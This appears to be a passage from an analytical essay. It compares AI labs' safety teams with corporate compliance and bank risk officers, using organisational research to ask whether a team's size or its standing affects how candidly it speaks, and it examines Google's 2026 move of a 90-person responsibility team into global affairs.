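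Safety researchers differ from these officers in ways that limit the comparison. A compliance officer mostly enforces existing law and can tell a manager that a plan is illegal, while a safety researcher often objects to something lawful based on a forecast. Compliance officers also speak almost entirely inside the company. Nobody expects a bank's head of risk to publish papers or argue with critics on a forum. The studies therefore measure things like losses, lawsuits and misconduct, and none measures signed, specific statements that could hurt the employer. The studies are most useful for understanding internal objections, the kind that Neel Nanda recommended and Alexander Turner spent months making.

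### Small offices with senior bosses

In the mid-1990s, most ethics offices at large American companies were tiny. *Corporate Ethics Practices in the Mid-1990s* (Weaver, Treviño and Cochran, 2013, a reprint of a 1999 article) describes a survey sent to 990 of the thousand largest companies in the United States, of which 254 replied. Of those that replied, 98% had put their ethical standards into a formal document, but only 30% had an office to look after them. Of those offices, 55% had at most one full-time professional and only 8% had more than ten.

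The firms that replied had about 26,000 employees on average, so one full-time officer would be roughly 0.004% of the staff. Google DeepMind's safety team is a larger share of Alphabet, even at the lowest estimate of 30 people.

Yet 72% of the people running these offices reported to an executive vice-president or someone more senior, including 18% who reported to the chief executive. An office can therefore be very small and still be close to the top. It can also have rank but little time devoted to its work. In the 54% of firms that had put a single officer in charge of ethics, more than half of those officers spent at most a tenth of their time on it, about half a day a week. The survey by Weaver and colleagues shows that size and rank often don't go together, but it can't show which matters more because it did not assess whether any of the programmes worked.

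Few researchers have measured compliance as a share of a company. In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (2022), the economists Francesco Trebbi and Miao Ben Zhang used occupation data from 2002 to 2014 to estimate that the average American firm spent 1.34% of its wage bill on obeying government rules. By the rough headcounts given earlier, safety staff make up 1.5% to 2.6% of Anthropic's workforce and about 4.4% of OpenAI's, which are somewhat higher than that share of wages.

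Trebbi and Zhang also found that the share was highest at workplaces of around 500 people and lower at bigger ones, presumably because one set of procedures can serve many employees. Google's very low share may partly reflect the same effect, since a method for testing a model costs about the same however many people work on maps and advertising. No one seems to have studied whether compliance staff speak more frankly where they make up more of the company.

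### Rank and pay in banks

There is much better evidence on standing, and most of it comes from the financial crisis of 2008. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, examined 72 American bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, which together held 78% of the assets in the US banking system. They scored each one every year from 1994 to 2009 on six points:

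- whether it had a chief risk officer, responsible for risk across the whole company
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives
- how the risk officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average bank's

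None of the six counts the risk department's staff. Ellul and Yerramilli combined them into an index using a statistical method that sets the weights, so they did not have to judge which mattered most.

Banks that scored higher on the index before the crisis did better during it. Ellul and Yerramilli measured tail risk, the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year. A bank that scored one standard deviation higher in 2005 and 2006 had about 10.6% lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008, equivalent to an average loss of about 8.9% on those days instead of 10%. Higher-scoring banks also had fewer bad loans and better returns. Banks with stronger risk management seemed at first to own fewer risky mortgage securities too, but that link faded once the calculation allowed for the unusual behaviour of the very largest banks.

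The share of banks with a chief risk officer rose from 40% in 1994 to 100% by 2008, and many still lost enormous sums, so having one can't explain which banks did well. The officers' rank and pay varied far more. Over the whole period, the risk officer was an executive officer in about 40% of cases and among the five best-paid people in about 20%. Ellul and Yerramilli also cite an earlier study of mortgage lenders, which found that loans defaulted less often when they came from firms where risk managers received a larger share of top executives' total pay.

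AI companies may be in the position the banks had reached by 2008. In 2024 Anthropic made its cofounder Jared Kaplan responsible for its safety policy, and OpenAI's board gave a committee led by an outside director the power to delay releases. Google DeepMind said in 2025 that its cofounder Shane Legg led its council on AGI safety. All three could therefore name a senior person responsible for safety. An index like the one used for banks would also need data on how the head of safety's pay compares with that of the executives who launch products, and on how often the board's committee meets. The companies publish little about either.

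In the bank study, cautious banks might have taken fewer risks and also promoted their risk officers, without the promotions causing the caution. Ellul and Yerramilli found some evidence for this. The banks that suffered most in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management over the next decade, and they did not strengthen it more than other banks did. Further tests suggested that changes in a bank's appetite for risk could not explain the whole result, though Ellul and Yerramilli say the two explanations are very hard to separate. In the same way, founders who worry about AI might both give safety researchers senior posts and tolerate their public warnings. If Anthropic's researchers were well placed and outspoken for that reason, promoting Google's researchers would not necessarily make them outspoken too.

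### Reaching the board, and keeping the job

A compliance officer who reports only to an executive depends on that executive to pass bad news to the board. American sentencing guidelines, which help judges set penalties for convicted companies, therefore favour letting the person who runs a compliance programme day to day report directly to the board. Corporate Compliance Insights' *Program management board oversight and reporting structures* explains that directors can't oversee compliance independently if everything they know about it comes from another department's managers.

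Ethics teams that sit inside another department are usually in the legal department. Ethisphere, a firm that sells ethics assessments and gives out awards, reports in *Future of ethics and compliance teams* that 71% of the companies it honours as the world's most ethical keep their ethics teams there. Only 23% have them report directly to senior leaders such as the chief executive. Ethisphere considers the legal department acceptable if the team still has access to the top of the company. In its 2026 figures, the chair of the board committee overseeing ethics was the person most often involved in judging the ethics chief's performance. That would make it harder for an executive whom the ethics chief has annoyed to write a damning appraisal alone. However, these are award-winning companies, and Ethisphere has an interest in praising them.

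Some regulators distrust having a chief compliance officer work under the company's top lawyer. When Pfizer settled a case over its drug marketing in 2009, the US government required it to avoid this arrangement. A company lawyer's job is to defend the company, which can mean discouraging people from writing down problems that a court might later read about.

Protection from dismissal matters because high rank is of little use to someone the chief executive can remove. Paul Moore, head of regulatory risk at the large British bank HBOS, had seniority and access to directors. He told a parliamentary committee in 2009 that the bank had nonetheless dismissed him for warning that it was growing too fast, and had replaced him with a sales manager. An accountancy firm's inquiry had rejected his complaint. HBOS nearly collapsed in 2008 and needed a rescue.

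European data protection law requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer who reports to the highest level of management. They may not dismiss or penalise the officer for doing the job, whether the officer works alone or has a staff of fifty. No similar rule seems to cover the head of an AI safety team, although whistleblower laws protect some of what that person might report.

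### Programmes that change little

A company can keep a formal ethics or safety programme that has little effect on what it does, which researchers call decoupling. Weaver, Treviño and Cochran studied this in *Integrated and decoupled corporate social performance* (1999), combining survey answers with company records. They expected outside pressure to produce programmes that are easy to decouple, such as a code of conduct that nobody consults. They expected that commitment by top managers could produce both these and programmes that affect daily work. The data generally supported both expectations.

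In a companion study, *Corporate ethics programs as control systems* (1999), the same researchers found that outside conditions had more influence on how much a programme covered, while managers' commitment had more influence on how it tried to control behaviour, such as through shared values or by catching and punishing offenders.

These findings complicate the idea that a safety brand keeps a lab candid. Governments, customers and journalists put more pressure on a safety-branded lab than on an advertising company, which should lead the lab to create more safety documents, committees and job titles. But whether researchers could use these to stop anything would depend mainly on the company's leaders. At Anthropic, where seven founders hold half the votes, those leaders are a very small group.

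Decoupling can do active harm. In *The Dangers of Decoupling*, Tammy MacLean and Michael Behnam (2010) studied a large American financial firm whose compliance programme was separate from the way it sold its products. The programme reassured outsiders, but employees saw that managers did not take it seriously, lost respect for it, and came to treat misleading customers as a normal part of selling. The misconduct eventually became public and ruined the reputation that the programme had helped to protect. MacLean and Behnam studied only one firm, and chose it because things had gone wrong there. But their findings suggest why David Robinson's complaint about OpenAI's culture deserves attention, since outsiders could read the safety reports he led as proof that the company was careful.

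Ethics and compliance officers describe a long struggle to get colleagues to take them seriously. For *Legitimating the legitimate* (2014), Linda Treviño, Niki den Nieuwenboer and colleagues interviewed 40 of them. Companies had often created these jobs to satisfy outsiders, and then made the work hard for the people in them. Diepenbrock's summary of the study, *Ethics and compliance officers face challenges to their legitimacy, study finds* (2017), reports that some officers avoided the word "ethics", which they called "the e-word", and talked about integrity or business principles instead. Others justified their budgets by counting the employees they had trained. Their work is hard to justify in a budget request because, as den Nieuwenboer put it, "the absence of scandal is your success".

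AI safety researchers have a similar problem, since a model that harms nobody looks the same whether or not the tests were good. The officers solved it by gaining influence, partly by toning down what they said, as Nanda does when he chooses technical words for a podcast. This is a reason to doubt that standing leads to candour. An officer who has spent years earning senior managers' trust also has more to lose by embarrassing them. A more recent study, *Growth Through Ethical Role Identity Work* (den Nieuwenboer, Treviño and colleagues), finds that colleagues see these officers as threatening and that the officers feel threatened in return. A better reporting line may help someone get a hearing in private but make them less likely to speak publicly.

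### What makes employees speak up

Ethics officers often count calls to a hotline, but the number is hard to interpret. Den Nieuwenboer told Diepenbrock that more calls could mean a successful programme or more bad behaviour. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) offered a partial answer in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, using records of more than a million reports that employees of American public companies had made through one provider's systems. Companies whose staff used the system more later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less to settle them. A one-standard-deviation increase in use was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less in settlements over three years.

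So frequent complaints from employees can be a good sign. They may have let companies fix problems before being sued over them, or well-run companies may both encourage reports and stay out of trouble. Either way, open complaints by Anthropic's staff are not in themselves evidence that Anthropic is worse than Google. But a report helps only if someone acts on it, and Google reportedly signed the Pentagon deal despite Turner's petition.

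Many of the reports that Stubben and Welch counted concern matters such as harassment or expenses, where the rules are clear and a manager can investigate. A warning that a research programme might end in catastrophe is much harder to resolve with an investigation.

In 2003 Elizabeth Morrison, Frances Milliken and Patricia Hewlin published interviews with 40 employees about why they keep quiet at work. Of these, 85% remembered at least one time when they had felt unable to raise a concern with a boss. They most often feared that people would label them or think badly of them. Many also feared damage to working relationships, and some saw no point in speaking. In her 2014 and 2023 reviews of the wider research, Morrison writes that before people speak up, they judge whether it is safe and whether it will do any good. Their own manager's behaviour affects both judgements.

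These findings are surprisingly similar to what AI researchers have reported. Nanda's fear that senior people would see safety staff as troublemakers is almost the same as the most common worry in the 2003 interviews. A Google employee described a sense of futility, telling the BBC that colleagues doubted they could change such a big company.

A safety team's share of its company could affect the second judgement. In a company of more than 100,000 people, a few dozen researchers may reasonably think their objection will make no difference, even if it is safe to raise. This mechanism differs from the one in the embedded-team argument and has the opposite effect. A sympathetic manager could probably change both judgements faster than any change in headcount would.

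### When like-minded colleagues are few

The best-known theory about proportions in the workplace comes from Rosabeth Moss Kanter's *Men and Women of the Corporation* (1977). Kanter studied a large industrial company whose sales force of about 300 included 20 women, often one or two to an office. She argued that when a minority makes up less than about 15% of a group, the majority treats its members as tokens, or representatives of their kind. Everyone notices what they do, the majority exaggerates its differences from them, and colleagues push them into stereotyped roles. Kanter thought the minority's small share caused these effects, and that they would ease as it grew towards a third.

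Safety staff make up far less than 15% of every company in this comparison. If Kanter's thresholds applied, moving from 2% to 4% would make no difference, and safety staff at Anthropic and OpenAI would be in about the same position as those at Google DeepMind. But job titles may be the wrong thing to count. About 10% of Anthropic's employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and many others presumably joined because they worry about AI. A worried researcher at Anthropic therefore has sympathetic colleagues throughout the company, whereas at Google they are probably much rarer outside the safety teams.

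Later researchers doubted that numbers alone explained what Kanter saw. Janice Yoder pointed out in 1991 that the women in the sales force, besides being few, had lower status in a job that people thought of as men's. For *The Glass Escalator* (1992), Christine Williams interviewed men working as nurses, librarians, primary school teachers and social workers. These men were also a small minority, but many found that employers hurried them towards promotion. Being rare hurt people who lacked status but helped those who already had it. Safety researchers at AI companies are well paid, scarce, and often respected for their technical work, so they may suffer less from being few than Kanter's theory predicts. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, as women in a mostly male field, had a harder time at Google.

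In a 2018 experiment, Damon Centola and colleagues had online groups of 20 to 30 people settle on a name for a face in a photograph, then added committed members who insisted on a new name. Groups usually switched when these members made up about a quarter of the group, and usually did not when there were fewer. Participants had no boss, no salary and no reason to care about the old name. If a similar threshold held in companies, neither Google's safety team nor Anthropic's could change how people there talk through numbers alone. Nate Soares's hope that 12 people could make it easier for others to speak depends on those people being respected.

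### Google moves its responsibility team

In late August 2026, Google told staff that it was moving an AI responsibility team of about 90 people from Google DeepMind to global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy. The move is a natural test of whether a team's size or its standing in the company matters more to its candour. Erin Woo of The Wall Street Journal first reported it after seeing the internal email. According to Drecksler's summary, *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team into the unit that runs* (2026), the team tests whether Google's models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and studies the psychological effects of chatbots on their users.

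DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dates the move to early September. Rohin Shah's AGI safety team is a separate group, and the reports do not mention it moving. The 90 people plus the 30 to 90 in core safety research would make 120 to 180 safety staff at Google, still under 0.2% of Alphabet.

Members of the team told managers that they expected to lose independence and to see less of what the Gemini teams were building. Some asked to join research groups that were staying in DeepMind, but Drecksler reports that Google refused. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also mentions a worry that the team would become worse at detecting threats. Google replied that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across its models and products.

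For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin and two colleagues, one of them a researcher at Google, interviewed people who were trying to build ethics into AI products. They found that company policies on ethics had little connection with what teams did. Launch dates took priority, and progress on ethics was hard to express in the numbers managers used to set goals. Frequent reorganisations also cut ethics workers off from the knowledge and relationships they needed. Because their companies gave them little support, workers who raised problems took the risk personally, particularly those from marginalised backgrounds. The interviewees had chosen to talk about a frustrating job, so they may not be typical.

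Google has moved such teams several times. One was Responsible Innovation, a group of about 30 people that reviewed products against the company's AI principles. WIRED's 2024 article *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* reports that Google moved the team into the compliance unit of global affairs in 2022, and that some members feared it would protect Google more than the public. OODA Loop's piece of the same title reports that by January 2024 the team had lost its leader and Google was restructuring it, though a spokesperson said its work would continue in a stronger form. A few months later, Google's *Building for our AI future* announced a move in the opposite direction.

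| Year | Team | Where it went | Google's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Responsible Innovation, about 30 people | Global affairs | More centralised governance across products |
| 2024 | Responsible AI teams in Google's research division | Google DeepMind | To be closer to where Google builds its models |
| 2026 | AI responsibility, about 90 people | Global affairs | To bring responsibility teams closer together |

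Each reason is sensible, but the last two are hard to reconcile. If being near the people who build the models was an advantage in 2024, the 2026 move reduced that advantage. Google may have decided that consistency across products matters more now that Gemini is in most of them.

The transfer didn't change the team's headcount or its share of Alphabet's staff, but members objected to their new reporting line and to losing contact with the Gemini teams. This suggests that size was not all that mattered to them. Some tried to change jobs, which gives the complaint more weight because asking to leave a team is a bigger step than complaining about its new boss, although some of them may have preferred research to policy work.

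The move may have strengthened the team. Ellul and Yerramilli's argument for a powerful risk officer depends on the officer being independent of the traders who profit from risk. Inside DeepMind, the people testing Gemini for dangers worked under the executive responsible for making Gemini succeed. That executive is now Koray Kavukcuoglu, who reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to Pichai and Hassabis (2026), in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. A manager outside the lab might find it easier to insist on a delay. Most of Ethisphere's award winners also place their compliance teams near the lawyers and policy staff.

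But global affairs has its own reason to dislike bad news, because it has to defend Google to legislators and regulators. A finding that many people become dependent on Google's chatbot would help a Gemini engineer who wanted to fix the problem, but would be very unwelcome to a lobbyist arguing that no new law is needed. OpenAI's economists answered to an executive with a similar job, Chris Lehane, who reportedly blocked some of their research. The Google team's work on psychological effects looks the most exposed to this pressure. Its weapons testing is probably less exposed, since Google has promised governments that it will do these tests and would look much worse if it skipped them.

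Too much else changed that summer to attribute what happens next to the reporting line alone. The transfer came three weeks after Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of the lab. Three DeepMind engineers told Fortune, in *How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026), that power was shifting from London to California and that Google was gradually absorbing the lab. One said that many people were upset about losing some of their separation from Alphabet. Members of the responsibility team may have shared that unhappiness.

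Google's October report on Gemini 4 Argon was the first document that might have shown an effect, but it is little help because much of the testing must have taken place before the team moved. A fairer test would be to count the unflattering findings about Google's products that team members publish under their names in the two years before and after September 2026, and compare that number with the number from the safety researchers who stayed in DeepMind. If only the transferred team's number fell, that would suggest that a team's standing in the company affects its candour when its size does not change, though it could also mean that its members no longer saw enough of Gemini to find problems.
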